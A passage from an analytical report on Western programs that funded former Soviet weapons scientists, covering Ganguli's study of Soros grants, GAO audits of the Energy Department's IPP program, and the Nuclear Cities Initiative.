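Ganguli took the last three papers each scientist had published before the program, noted the year of the earliest one, and looked for a jump in later results between scientists whose earliest paper dated from 1987 and those whose dated from 1988. This avoided comparing scientists who had two papers since 1988 with those who had three, which is a large difference in output over about five years. Scientists could not have manipulated the date of that earliest paper, because even the 1988 papers had appeared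 at least four years before Soros announced his fund.

The cutoff did not perfectly separate recipients from others. Only 26 percent of scientists just above it appear in the records as recipients, since many who were eligible never applied. So do 11 percent of those just below it, which Ganguli attributes to errors in matching names and publications. Crossing the cutoff therefore raised a scientist's chance of getting the grant by about 15 percentage points. The method allows for this by dividing the jump in results by the jump in grants:

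effect of a grant = difference in average papers ÷ difference in share receiving the grant

From 1994 to 1997, scientists just below the cutoff published an average of 1.65 papers and those just above it 1.97, a difference of 0.32. Dividing that by 0.148, the exact difference in the share receiving grants, gives about 2.2 extra papers per grant. Ganguli's own estimate is 1.9, based on 2,602 scientists and adjusted for trends on each side of the cutoff and for career length.

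Scientists just above and just below the cutoff were similar in field, career length and earlier output, though 71 percent of those above it were in Russia, compared with 64 percent of those below. Ganguli repeated the analysis for scientists with one more paper, who were eligible on both sides of 1988, and found no jump. She also tested for an effect from an imaginary grant program ten years earlier and found none. These checks make it less likely that her main results came from the way she built the sample.

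The main statistical weakness is that, for most scientists, she knew only the year of each publication. Her estimates use nine yearly groups, and margins of error calculated from so few groups are often too narrow.

### Effects on research and staying in science

The margins in the table are 95 percent ranges calculated from the draft's standard errors. Ganguli counted scientists as staying in science if they published at least one paper in the period, and as emigrating if a later paper gave a foreign address.

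| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of $500 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +1.1 to +2.7 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | −0.2 to +6.1 |
| Stayed in science, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points | −17 to +33 |
| Stayed in science, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | +1 to +80 |
| Emigrated after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points | −28 to +4 |

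The grant more than doubled the number of papers recipients published in the first four years. Ganguli calculates that the foundation paid about $100 for each additional paper, excluding the cost of running the program. The difference in publications between recipients and non-recipients peaked in 1999 and 2000.

That is a surprisingly long effect for a single payment of $500. The money may have supported scientists through the worst years until conditions improved. The grant's prestige may also have helped them win other grants, in which case the estimate includes the effects of that later money. Foreign donors were paying for about half of Russian basic science in 1995, by one official's estimate. Scientists who missed the $500 could therefore have found support elsewhere, in which case the estimate understates the difference between receiving a grant and receiving none at all.

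A second, more cautious comparison included all scientists just above the cutoff, whether or not they took the money. Their publication rate rose by about 20 percent relative to that of scientists just below it, although this result was only weakly significant. A smaller effect would be expected because most of the eligible scientists had not received grants.

The evidence on staying in science is less precise. The estimated increase of 41 points is very large, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could have been very small. The grant also had no clear effect on staying until about five years after scientists received it, which seems odd. Location explains part of the delay. Outside Moscow, the grant raised the share staying in science by 38 points as early as 1994 to 1997. In Moscow, the estimate was negative but very imprecise, and it pulled down the overall figure. Scientists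 there had higher living costs, better-paid alternatives outside science and more foreign donors nearby, so $500 probably mattered less to them.

The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), keeps the draft's main findings. It reports in its abstract that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff, significantly increased the number who stayed in science and had long-lasting effects. In the draft's abstract, Ganguli also wrote that a relatively small amount of funding could affect brain drain. The published abstract omits that claim, which is a reason to treat the draft's results on emigration as provisional.

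### Effects on emigration

A cash grant could reduce emigration by letting scientists support themselves at home, or increase it by paying for a visa and a plane ticket. Across the whole sample, Ganguli found no statistically significant effect. Outside Moscow the estimate was close to zero, but in Moscow the grant appeared to cut emigration by 32 percentage points among scientists who kept publishing. She suggests that leaving was easier from the capital, which had the embassies and the main international airport, so more people there were deciding whether to go.

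The Moscow estimate is probably too large. Only about 21 of the 211 scientists just below the cutoff who kept publishing emigrated. Even if all 21 had lived in Moscow, only about a quarter of the Moscow scientists in that group would have left, so the grant could not have reduced a typical scientist's chance of leaving by 32 percentage points. The estimate applies only to people whose grant depended on the cutoff, and they may have been unusually likely to leave. But when Ganguli compared everyone just above the cutoff with everyone just below it, she found no clear effect on emigration, in Moscow or elsewhere. The grant may have kept some Moscow scientists from emigrating, but these results do not show that it kept a third of them from leaving.

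The team grants, by contrast, seem to have increased emigration. The ISF's original scores no longer existed, so Ganguli could not compare scientists just above and below a precise cutoff. She instead matched 1,027 winners with 1,027 similar scientists who had applied for the $500 grant but had not won a team grant. Among those who kept publishing, 21 percent of the winners later emigrated, compared with 16 percent of the others. Ganguli thinks the grants probably kept the winners productive long enough to find jobs abroad.

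The winners may simply have been slightly better scientists, though. Their average score was 4.1, against 3.7 for the comparison group, and Ganguli found in other research that productive scientists were more likely to emigrate. This is why matching gives weaker evidence than a cutoff. But if the effect is real, grants that build scientists' international reputations can also help them leave.

### What the results mean for weapons experts

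The ISF's rule excluded many of the people who most worried Western governments. A physicist who had spent the late 1980s designing warheads would have written secret reports, which did not count toward the three papers required. A few weapons experts may have qualified, since the approved journals included one on the physics of combustion and explosions. But Ganguli's estimates cover scientists who had a modest record of open publication, and weapons experts may have responded differently to money.

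The study also did not measure whether anyone helped a foreign weapons program. A biologist who published in Moscow while advising Iran by e-mail would count as having stayed in science, and an engineer who went to work in a North Korean missile factory would be grouped with colleagues who left science to open a shop. Keeping people in science could even increase the risk, because a physicist who has kept working is more useful to a foreign program than one who has sold cars for ten years.

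The results support part of the income argument for grants. When pay had collapsed, a small sum changed scientists' careers, and it seems to have mattered most where they had few alternatives. At the ISTC's top rates, a senior weapons scientist could earn $500 in about 25 days. Money on that scale probably influenced where weapons experts worked, though Ganguli's study cannot show whether it influenced their willingness to sell secrets.

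### Which scientists emigrated and how they fared

In 1992, Congress authorized CRDF to offer alternatives to emigration. That same year, it also passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, which let scientists from the former Soviet Union move to the United States without a job offer.

Nobody knows exactly how many scientists emigrated. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002), a study funded by CRDF, reports estimates ranging from 7,000 to 40,000 researchers for 1993 to 1996. It also cites an estimate that for each scientist who emigrated, ten left science for other work in Russia. *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream* (Pronskikh, 2026) cites reconstructions from publication records that put the number of emigrants at around 15,000 from the 1990s through the 2010s. As many as 2,000 to 3,000 of them worked in particle and nuclear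 physics, which is close to weapons research, though most particle physicists have never worked on nuclear weapons.

*Who Leaves and Who Stays* (Ganguli) covers more than 15,000 Russian scientists who had published in top Soviet journals, and finds that those who emigrated were younger, more productive and more likely to be men than those who stayed. *Immigration & Ideas* (Ganguli 2012) adds that the emigrants were more likely to come from Moscow and to have already written papers with foreigners. Scientists like these could most easily find jobs in the West, so those who stayed behind included many with fewer legitimate ways out. This is a reason to aim grants at provincial institutes.

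*Immigration & Ideas* also measures how knowledge travels with people. Ganguli traced 809 Russian scientists who moved to the United States between 1992 and 2002 and compared their Soviet-era papers with similar papers by scientists who had stayed in Russia. After the emigrants arrived, American researchers cited their old papers more often, even though the papers had been in print all along. The increase was small and lasted only a few years. Language probably explains some of it, since few Americans read Russian. If weapons knowledge travels in a similar way, a recruiter would gain more from hiring an expert than from buying the expert's reports.

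Pronskikh argues that emigrant scientists who reached the United States in the early and mid-1990s often became professors or led laboratory groups, while equally able scientists who came after about 2000 had more modest careers. Pronskikh emphasizes demand rather than the usual explanation that the best scientists left first. Early arrivals brought methods that American laboratories lacked, and once they had published and taught them, later arrivals had less to offer. The immigration law also expired, more Chinese and Indian scientists with American doctorates competed for the same jobs, and attitudes toward foreigners hardened after the September 11 attacks. Many later arrivals worked under successful compatriots in what the sociologist Izabela Wagner calls "ghetto laboratories", with little chance of an independent career.

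Pronskikh's argument about demand is plausible, but it relies on named cases, broad statistics and personal experience of one laboratory. Pronskikh acknowledges that no register links emigrants to their later careers. Without one, it is hard to establish that the early and late arrivals were equally able. Dezhina and Graham's figures also suggest that emigrants in the early 1990s fared less well than the famous cases imply. About 70 percent of the researchers who left around the end of the Soviet Union continued in science abroad, but only 20 to 40 percent of those who left in 1992 and 1993 did.

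## Government audits of who was paid and what changed

Ganguli could measure what the Soros grants achieved because scientists' papers are public. The agencies that paid weapons experts had no comparable record of who had sold secrets, so they reported how many people they had paid and how many jobs they had created. Between 1999 and 2007, GAO reviewed the Energy Department's IPP program twice and the State Department's part in the science centers once, and was much more critical of IPP.

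### The 1999 review of IPP

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) was the first independent review of IPP and covered 79 projects and 15 institutes. Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a short summary of the review, reports that IPP had spent 63 percent of its money in the United States and that some of the scientists were still helping Russian weapons programs. It adds that some were helping other countries' weapons programs, which would be far more serious, but GAO did not repeat that claim when it discussed the review in 2007.

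GAO (1999) later told Congress that the department may also have given Russian scientists dual-use information with defense applications. Other projects were harmless but unproductive. Government Executive's *Building a Better Cockroach Toxin* describes one that cost nearly $300,000. Russian biological warfare institutes believed they had a toxin that would kill cockroaches inside computers and submarines without a damaging dust, but American researchers could not reproduce it.

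Congress responded by limiting the American laboratories to 35 percent of IPP's annual funds. It also barred the program from paying scientists who had never worked on weapons and those still working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. Congress did not mention nuclear weapons in the ban on current weapons work.

### Weapons experience among the people IPP paid

The Energy Department reported that IPP had paid more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians by April 2007. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined how many of them had ever worked on weapons. The auditors selected 207 of the program's 929 projects, favoring active and expensive ones. Of these, 42 had not yet paid anyone, 14 were inactive, and 54 had no reliable list of participants, partly because the department had not collected such lists before 2000. That left 97 projects to examine.

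To be paid, participants had to tell the organization paying them (the ISTC, the STCU or CRDF) whether they had weapons experience. Their institute's director and then the responsible ministry certified the answers. GAO counted the participants who had not claimed any weapons experience, and separately counted those born in 1970 or later, who were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed.

| Participants in the 97 projects | People | Pay |
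|---|---|---|
| Did not claim weapons experience | 3,472 (54%) | $10.1 million (40%) |
| Born in 1970 or later | 972 (15%) | $3.6 million (14%) |
| Everyone | 6,453 | $25.1 million |

These figures imply that people who claimed weapons experience received about $5,000 each and the others about $2,900, so IPP favored declared experts to some extent. But 58 of the 97 projects did not meet the department's requirement that at least 60 percent of participants have Soviet-era weapons experience. Officials at the American laboratories disagreed about what the minimum was, and one did not know it existed.

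Physics Today's *DOE aid to Russian weapons scientists said to abet Iran* (2008) reported that more than half of the scientists said they had no weapons experience. Representative John Dingell, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, went further in *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*, saying that more than half had no involvement with weapons. GAO had shown only that they did not claim any weapons experience. The ISTC and CRDF had no code for "no experience", so a missing code could mean that a scientist had none or preferred not to disclose it. Three laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law made it illegal even to ask. Institutes that wanted grants, however, had a reason to exaggerate their staff's experience. The true share without weapons experience could therefore be above or below 54 percent.

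The department objected that GAO had not chosen a representative sample, which GAO had acknowledged. The department also said that its financial records for all projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and had received most of the money. GAO doubted that anyone could have checked all those records in the time the department took to reply.

Both sides could be right. A majority of all 16,770 people would have claimed weapons experience if about 52 percent of those outside GAO's sample did, compared with 46 percent inside it. By GAO's own figures, 60 percent of the pay went to people who claimed experience. But a bare majority would still fall short of the department's minimum, and thousands of the 16,770 would have declared no weapons background.

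The department said that each project went through eight to ten stages of review, but the reviewers had little information about the scientists. Russia would not provide résumés. Officials at five laboratories said they lacked the time or means to check credentials, and thought this was headquarters' job. Headquarters usually checked only the leading scientists and a few of their colleagues.

The people paid could also differ from those named in the proposal. The proposal for a $1 million search for useful biological compounds listed 27 people, but the project eventually paid 152. On a Ukrainian project to develop straw-fired boilers, the department reviewed 18 people and CRDF paid 24, only 5 of whom were on the original list. A laboratory official was confident that a $250,000 project supported former biological weapons scientists. When GAO visited in July 2007, the Russian project leader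 said that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work, and the department canceled the project that month.

GAO and the department also disagreed about younger staff. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO contacted in Russia and Ukraine said that IPP money helped them recruit and keep young scientists. GAO thought the program might be prolonging the risk it was set up to reduce. The department answered that projects sometimes needed younger people to succeed, and officials at Lawrence Livermore argued that older experts could pass their weapons knowledge on to younger ones. If so, that is a reason to monitor young scientists, but also a reason not to help weapons institutes hire more of them.

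### Days worked on science center projects

GAO was less critical of the science centers in 2001. More than half of the people on American-funded projects were senior weapons scientists, according to their own governments.

Most of the senior scientists on American projects worked on them only part-time. GAO found that 3,156 of the 6,544 spent 50 days or fewer on the projects in 2000. GAO grouped the scientists by days worked, and the midpoints of those ranges suggest that together they did about as much project work as 2,100 full-time employees. A headcount therefore greatly overstates how much weapons expertise the program had redirected.

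Auditors also could not find out whether someone else was paying a scientist for the same hours. The State Department accepted GAO's main findings and said that following scientists outside their projects would be impractical. It also cited anecdotal evidence that the United States and its partners had reached about half of all senior weapons scientists. The funders together had employed about 21,000, which would be half only if there had been about 42,000 in total, toward the low end of the estimates.

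### The jobs IPP said it had created

The Energy Department reported that 50 IPP projects had led to 2,790 long-term private sector jobs. The number came from an annual survey by the United States Industry Coalition, an association of the program's American partner companies. Nobody audited the answers that companies and institutes gave. One large company had estimated its number of jobs by dividing its spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of the Russian engineers in its Moscow office.

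GAO reviewed 48 of the 50 projects. It could not confirm many of the jobs in these projects and found three claims especially doubtful. Arnaudo, in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, writes that GAO could not verify the jobs in 48 projects, but 48 is the number it reviewed.

| Source of the jobs | Jobs claimed | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Thorium reactor fuel | 510 | A separate department contract had supported over 400; at most 12 people were still working on it |
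| Radioisotopes | 350 | At most 160 at the institute GAO visited, mostly part-time |
| One company's projects at two institutes | 250 | At one institute, production had not started and no scientist had a new job |

Together these claims amount to 1,110 jobs, about 40 percent of the total. Some of the jobs did exist. The thorium project employed hundreds of people for a time, but public money paid most of them and the work ended without a commercial product.

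Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time. The department replied that part-time work counted because it still tied a weapons scientist to a civilian activity. That is a fair defense of ISTC-style engagement, but a weak defense of a figure the department presented as long-term private sector jobs. The department also complained that GAO had declined an offer of more documents about the radioisotope jobs, and said it had since confirmed the original number. GAO replied that the institute's officials had said they were not the source of the figure, and that the department had not shared its new evidence.

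### The dispute over Iran's Bushehr reactor

In February 2008 Dingell and another Democratic congressman, Bart Stupak, accused the department of funding institutes that worked for Iran. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Department of Energy Program Funds Russian Nuclear Work in Iran* (2008) identifies two institutes that had worked on Bushehr, the nuclear power reactor Russia was building in Iran. The Scientific Research Institute of Measuring Systems worked on the control systems and had $2.65 million in IPP projects. The design bureau OKBM worked on pumps and ventilation, and the department had approved two projects there for about $1 million each.

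These sums total about $4.7 million, but Physics Today reported that the two institutes had received $3.4 million. Some of the difference may be money the department had approved but not yet paid. Both of OKBM's projects were still drafts when GAO's auditors met its officials in July 2007.

The energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, told the committee that the projects "are not enhancing the Iranian nuclear program". He said several agencies had vetted them and scientists got paid only after delivering results. He added that international inspectors would monitor the Bushehr reactor and Russia would take back the spent fuel, which would make it harder for Iran to extract weapons material. But the State Department had said the reactor gave Iran cover for buying sensitive technology, and Bodman admitted the two positions were inconsistent. He had received the accusation only 15 hours before the hearing.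 Arnaudo reports that Bodman could not say whether the money went to the institutes' overhead, or whether the program complied with a 2005 law against nuclear assistance to state sponsors of terrorism.

Nobody showed that IPP money had paid for work on Bushehr. But paying on delivery does not rule out indirect help, because a grant that covers part of an institute's costs frees the institute's other money for other work. Congress had already barred IPP from funding an institute if the energy secretary found that it had been in contact with a country of concern about weapons. Bushehr was a civilian reactor, so work on it did not clearly fall under that ban.

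The more damaging charge was that officials did not know about the Iranian work. Stupak said that in January, witnesses from both departments could not tell him whether they were funding institutes that worked on Iran's nuclear program. The congressmen cited the institutes' own slide presentations as evidence. In a later statement by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Dingell said that officials sometimes learned of such work only after the projects ended. This undercuts the argument that grants kept sponsors informed, since an institute's contract with Iran should be much easier to discover than a scientist's private deal.

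The department then reviewed every IPP payment since 1994. It found at least one institute of possible concern and canceled two projects there, according to the follow-up notes published with GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). The department's intelligence office also began checking the lists of participants.

### Measuring sales that did not happen

Scheinman (2008), in *Summary of Written Testimony of Adam M. Scheinman*, told Congress on the Energy Department's behalf that IPP's purpose was to impede proliferators' access to weapons expertise. The numbers of people paid and jobs created don't measure this, because both can rise while the danger stays the same. For example, a project that adds 125 people with no weapons knowledge raises the number of people paid without making weapons expertise harder for proliferators to obtain.

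Counting sales would be more direct, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the grants worked. In the earlier made-up example, 10,000 experts together make 10 sales on average without grants and 5 with them. If outsiders detect one sale in ten, they would expect to find 1 without grants and 0.5 with them. The chance of finding none is then about 37 percent without grants (*e*<sup>−1</sup>) and 61 percent with them (*e*<sup>−0.5</sup>). If someone first thought it equally likely that the grants worked or did nothing, finding no sales should make them only about 62 percent confident that the grants worked.

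The White House budget office faced this problem when it assessed the State Department's programs in 2004. *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* gives them 100 percent for purpose and design but 60 percent for results. *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, a summary of the same assessment, suggests regular surveys to track scientists' attitudes. Ball and Gerber's survey was a measure of this kind and, despite its limits, came closer to measuring the goal than a headcount did.

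The Energy Department's targets were also out of date. The department aimed to engage 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and to find private jobs for 11,000 by 2019. To get the first figure, it started with a 1991 estimate of 60,000 experts at risk, subtracted those whom other programs had reached, and allowed for people who had left the field. By 2006 the department accepted that only about 35,000 remained, but it kept the old targets.

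After GAO's criticism, the department dropped both measures from its 2010 budget request. The only remaining measure compared other contributors' spending on the program with the US government's. This was easier to verify but an even weaker indicator of whether anyone was selling secrets. The department also commissioned an intelligence-based assessment of the threat, as GAO had wanted.

### Whether agencies' interests shaped the measures

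Sharon Weiner, drawing on archives and extensive interviews, argues that the agencies used poor measures partly because of their own interests. In Weiner's account, the science centers, IPP and the Nuclear Cities Initiative worked with many weapons experts but found new careers for few of them. All three came to emphasize how many people they had engaged, and paid less attention to whether those people had weapons skills. Weiner adds that this shift in emphasis caused serious disputes with Moscow and made the programs harder to defend in Washington.

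GAO's findings on IPP fit this argument well. The American laboratories that received part of the budget also proposed the projects, classified the participants' weapons experience and oversaw the work. When the Energy Department extended IPP to Libya, its own laboratories received 97 percent of the $934,000 it spent on that effort by May 2007. The department explained that Libya was paying its own scientists. The department also used IPP to support an American plan for expanding nuclear power, and a senior official told GAO that this was meant to keep the program relevant.

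Weiner's self-interest explanation fits the State Department less well. The department "graduated" institutes from its science center funding once they could pay salaries regularly and attract other money, which reduced the reach of its own program. Meanwhile, the Energy Department had 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered graduated. Self-interest also cannot fully explain the headcounts, because Russian secrecy would have made weapons skills hard to verify even for an agency with no budget to protect.

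The National Research Council's 1996 review of the ISTC had been much more favorable. The council had no comparison group either, and got much of its information from institute directors and ISTC officials. But it was reviewing a different program at a time when salaries went unpaid for months. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 institutes in GAO's review said that salaries arrived regularly, and a senior Russian atomic energy official called IPP no longer relevant. Even Dingell acknowledged that the program may have helped in the 1990s.

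The council and Weiner also applied different standards. The council asked whether grants reduced the temptation to sell, while Weiner asked whether experts had moved permanently into civilian work. If the danger came mainly from a few years of extreme hardship, temporary support could have been enough, and the lack of new careers would matter less. Russia's economy did recover, growing by about 6 percent a year from 1998 to 2006. This argument supports the early science center grants better than IPP, which was still starting projects in Russia in 2007. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes also told GAO that IPP's payments arrived three months to a year late, which would have made them less useful to anyone who urgently needed money.

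## The Nuclear Cities Initiative and the shrinking of Russia's closed weapons cities

Unlike science center grants, which allowed physicists to stay at weapons institutes, the Energy Department's Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI) could succeed only if people left weapons work for lasting civilian jobs. Bunn, Luongo and von Hippel write in *Retooling Russia's Nuclear Cities* that the idea came largely from a council of American and Russian experts. All three belonged to the council, as did Yevgeny Avrorin of Snezhinsk. The two governments signed the NCI agreement on September 22, 1998, a month after Russia's financial crash.

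### Minatom's plan and NCI's budget

Lev Ryabev, Minatom's first deputy minister, explained Russia's goals at a Princeton University conference in March 2000. *Helping Russia Downsize its Nuclear Complex* (Bukharin, Feiveson and colleagues, 2000) reports that Minatom planned to cut its weapons workforce from about 75,000 to 40,000 by 2005. It would end weapons work at two of its four warhead assembly plants and at one of the two plants that made plutonium and uranium parts. Minatom expected to spend $500 million on consolidating weapons work and clearing out surplus buildings, and another $500 million on civilian jobs, or about $14,000 for each of the 35,000 people leaving. It thought this would take 10 to 12 years with Russian money alone. That money was unreliable, since by October 1999 the government had paid out only about a quarter of the $40 million it had budgeted for the year.

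NCI's budgets were far too small to pay for all the jobs needed. According to NTI, the program's budget was $15 million for fiscal 1999, $7.5 million for 2000, $26.6 million for 2001 and $21 million for 2002, about $70 million in total. At Minatom's estimated cost per job, that would have paid for about 4,900 jobs, a seventh of the number needed, even if the Energy Department had spent all of it on creating jobs. In 1999 department officials had thought the program might receive $600 million over five years.

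Congress wanted firm commitments to close weapons plants before it paid for conversion, while Minatom thought it irresponsible to lay off nuclear workers before they had other work or a decent pension. For fiscal 2001, Congress offered $10 million to help close the Avangard warhead plant in Sarov and the Start plant in Zarechny if Russia formally agreed to close some of its assembly facilities. The two governments had not completed that agreement by October 2001. According to NTI, closing the two plants and finding work for their 10,000 surplus employees would have cost about ten times what Congress offered.

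### Projects in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk

NCI started in three cities. Its largest employer was a computing center in Sarov. A Western manufacturer had sold Russia 16 high-speed computers in violation of American export law, and they had ended up in the weapons institute. Minatom agreed to move them to the new civilian center if NCI helped pay for it. GAO reviewed the program in May 2001 and found that the center's staff mostly did part-time contract research for Los Alamos and still worked on weapons at the institute. The center had also begun to find private customers, including an international bank that was trying out its software. Energy Department officials hoped it would employ more than 500 people by 2005.

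In Snezhinsk, six people left the weapons institute in February 2000 to start a company selling and servicing bar-code equipment. NCI gave it $395,000. Of the eight NCI projects meant to produce self-supporting businesses, only this one had created jobs by the time of GAO's review. NCI also paid for work on explosive charges for oil wells, a type of product that Sarov's weapons experts later studied under ISTC project 2045.

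Zheleznogorsk, which made plutonium, had less success. One project was supposed to expand a plant for recycling mercury lamps, but Minatom would not bring the technology out of the restricted part of the city, and the department canceled the project after spending $2,000 of its $250,000. Another tested whether local farmers could grow canola for oil. The mayor preferred barley, which could feed livestock and make beer and vodka that the city could tax. The American official in charge tried to visit to promote canola but could not get a permit. The department spent about $114,000 on the project before giving up.

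About half of NCI's 26 projects paid for things like school exchanges, medical equipment and business training, and were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. The department thought these projects would make the cities more attractive to investors, but none of the company officials GAO interviewed said so. The department also gave the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development $1.5 million to set up small business lending. By February 2001 the bank had made 279 loans, averaging $3,879, mostly to shops and traders. A senior Minatom official had no objection to butchers and florists but did not think they solved the problem of what to do with weapons scientists. He had a point, but in Snezhinsk about a third of the borrowers were former institute engineers, physicists or computer specialists, some of whom had left years earlier.

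### GAO's count of jobs and spending

NCI's projects employed about 370 people, mostly part-time. Russian officials told GAO that most of the scientists among them still worked on weapons and drew a state salary. By December 2000 the program had spent $15.9 million, with about 70 percent going to American laboratories and Department of Energy headquarters and 30 percent to activities in Russia. Three-quarters of what the laboratories spent in the United States went to staff and overhead.

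This is about $43,000 for each person employed, three times Minatom's estimate for a lasting job. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NCI because new programs have start-up costs and some projects were never supposed to employ anyone. The figure falls to under $13,000 if only the $4.7 million spent in Russia is counted, but the work was mostly temporary and part-time.

The Energy Department replied that GAO had paid too much attention to jobs and too little to NCI's broader goal of diversifying the cities' economies so that Russia could shrink its weapons complex. That describes the goal reasonably well, but it does not excuse the results. The program's stated purpose in the agreement was to create jobs, Russian officials judged it by that standard, and the department had set no target for how many jobs it would create or how much of the complex it would help close.

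Ryabev complained more bluntly in a letter to Senator Pete Domenici, who oversaw NCI's budget, that 200 American specialists had visited the three cities in 1999 for a program that had so far created 100 jobs. Russians called these trips "nuclear tourism".

### The conversion of the Avangard warhead plant

Avangard, in Sarov, was the first Soviet factory to make nuclear weapons on an industrial scale, and it became NCI's showpiece. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory signed a contract with Avangard's new commercial foundation in March 2000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2000) described a plan to move the security fence so that some of the weapons buildings would stand in the open part of the city. Workers would then convert the buildings for making kidney dialysis equipment. Avangard had already made dialysis machines for several years, and Livermore hoped the business would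 eventually employ several hundred former weapons builders.

The first steps went quickly. Widener reports in *Nuclear Cities Face Uncertainty* (2001) that NCI moved a mile-long concrete fence, and in August 2000 the US energy secretary opened the new business park. But when GAO's auditors came to Sarov the next month, Russia refused to let them see Avangard.

NCI set aside about $1.5 million for the site and IPP another $1.25 million. In September 2001 Avangard and Fresenius Medical Care, a large dialysis company, signed a joint venture agreement. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that ran NCI, announced in *Joint Venture Established Between Russian Weapons Plant And the Largest Dialysis Provider* (2001) that the new company, FRESAR, would make disposable dialysis supplies and sell them in Russia and Europe. Widener wrote that the dialysis company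 had already moved in, but the assembly lines were not due to start until the end of 2003.

It is unclear whether they ever did. In 2005 the Energy Department described NCI's achievements in an appendix to the National Research Council's *Innovating for Profit in Russia* (2006). It listed moved fences, renovated buildings and new businesses, but not a dialysis factory. Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Program Expires*, a retrospective from the following year, does not mention one either. Both summaries are short, so the omission does not prove that the venture failed. But a working medical factory inside a former warhead plant would have been NCI's best advertisement, and its supporters would probably have mentioned it.

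NCI deserves only a small part of the credit for the warhead plant's closure, though Arms Control Today gives it some. Bukharin reports that the Russian government had decided in the summer of 1998, before the NCI agreement, to end weapons work at Avangard by 2003, and that the plant had already lost about 30 percent of its workforce. NCI may have made the closure easier, but it did not provide for most of the people affected. *Conversion Challenges in Russian Nuclear Cities* (Rumyantsev and Kholodov, 2003) puts the planned layoffs at Avangard at 3,500, while Fresenius had expected to hire about 150 people at first and perhaps 1,000 in time.

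### Why few companies invested

Foreigners had to apply for a permit at least 45 days before visiting a closed city, and Russia did not always grant one. The Energy Department listed 25 refusals between 1999 and early 2001, including one to a US senator, though Russia later approved many of the trips. An NCI project collapsed after an American laboratory official could not inspect fiber-optic equipment in Snezhinsk that he had seen two years earlier on an IPP visit. Few companies would accept these restrictions when they could build a factory somewhere else.

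Permits were only one obstacle to doing business in the closed cities. The cities were remote, and their residents had always depended on the state and had rarely run businesses. Russia's tax system was erratic and its courts gave investors little protection. Many residents also liked living behind a fence, which had kept out some of the crime and disorder of the 1990s.

Bukharin and colleagues doubted that private business could have absorbed the surplus workers in time, even under better conditions. They pointed out that when the United States closed its own weapons plants, government cleanup, at about $6 billion a year, replaced much of the lost work. They suggested that Western governments spend a few percent of their cleanup and nonproliferation research budgets on contracts with Russian institutes, where low salaries would let the money pay for more work.

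The most successful business GAO found in Sarov had no help from the US government. An American computer company had hired a handful of scientists there in the early 1990s and employed about 100 by 2000. They had left the weapons institute, worked full time and earned up to three times their old pay. The company also found access difficult, but it needed mathematicians, and software does not have to be trucked out of a closed city. Its manager advised NCI to look for companies that needed the scientists' research skills instead of trying to start new ventures in the cities.

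Italy backed a similar approach in the European Nuclear Cities Initiative, which proposed to hire older weapons scientists in Sarov and Snezhinsk to work on environmental and energy problems for European customers. Its planners had concluded that the cities could not support many new businesses in the near future. They wanted $50 million over five years and had a list of 34 projects, each expected to create 20 to 50 jobs. But in early 2001 Italy was considering paying for only one project, and some other European governments did not think unemployed scientists were much of a danger. They preferred to spend money on securing nuclear materials.

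### Jobs from Russian programs and the uranium deal

Russia's own efforts created many more jobs than NCI, at least on paper.

| Source of jobs | Reported jobs | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| NCI, by 2001 (GAO) | 370 | Mostly part-time |
| NCI, by 2006 (Arms Control Today) | About 1,600 | No breakdown of who got them |
| Minatom's conversion program, 1998–2001 (Rumyantsev and Kholodov) | 8,173 | Planned 15,000 |
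| Public employment program, by 2000 (Rumyantsev and Kholodov) | 13,300 | Includes existing jobs that it saved |

The two Russian figures may overlap, because the employment program grew out of the conversion program. Rumyantsev and Kholodov, who ran an NCI-supported business center in Snezhinsk, also write that many of the jobs paid for by the cities' investment funds were at municipal enterprises or never existed.

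For a while the closed cities could also offer tax breaks to outside companies. This attracted companies that were more interested in lowering their taxes than in building factories there. In 1997 outside businesses registered in Sarov received 246 billion rubles, three times what went into the city budget, while the weapons institute owed its staff 100 billion rubles in wages. Moscow abolished the tax breaks after local officials were accused of taking kickbacks.

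A 1993 uranium deal was arguably the most effective conversion program, though nobody had designed it as one. Under the deal, the United States was buying 500 tons of Russian weapons uranium, diluted for use as reactor fuel. Thousands of people in the closed cities took apart warheads and processed the uranium. By March 2000 Russia had received more than $1.5 billion, of which about $300 million went to facilities in the nuclear cities. That $300 million was more than 60 times what NCI had spent in Russia by the end of that year. The work also used skills people already had. At Seversk, most of those who had made weapons parts now destroyed them. Rumyantsev and Kholodov found that conversion had worked only at plants that did this kind of work or had changed their production very little.

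### The merger with IPP and the liability dispute

GAO had recommended combining NCI with IPP, which had similar goals and stricter rules for choosing projects. The department put both under one office in 2002. Problems with NCI's legal basis arose the following year.

The 1998 agreement was due for renewal in September 2003. By then the United States wanted stronger protection against lawsuits over accidents on its projects, modeled on the 1992 agreement for Nunn-Lugar work. Under those terms Russia would be liable for any nuclear accident at its facilities, even one caused deliberately, as Arms Control Today explained in 2005. Russia refused. NCI's computer centers and business courses were unlikely to cause a nuclear accident, but its renewal seems to have been held up because the same dispute affected a much larger program to dispose of plutonium. Kucia's *Liability Concerns Jeopardize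 Renewal of Nonproliferation Programs* quotes an official who saw the argument as a rehearsal for negotiations over the plants that program would build.

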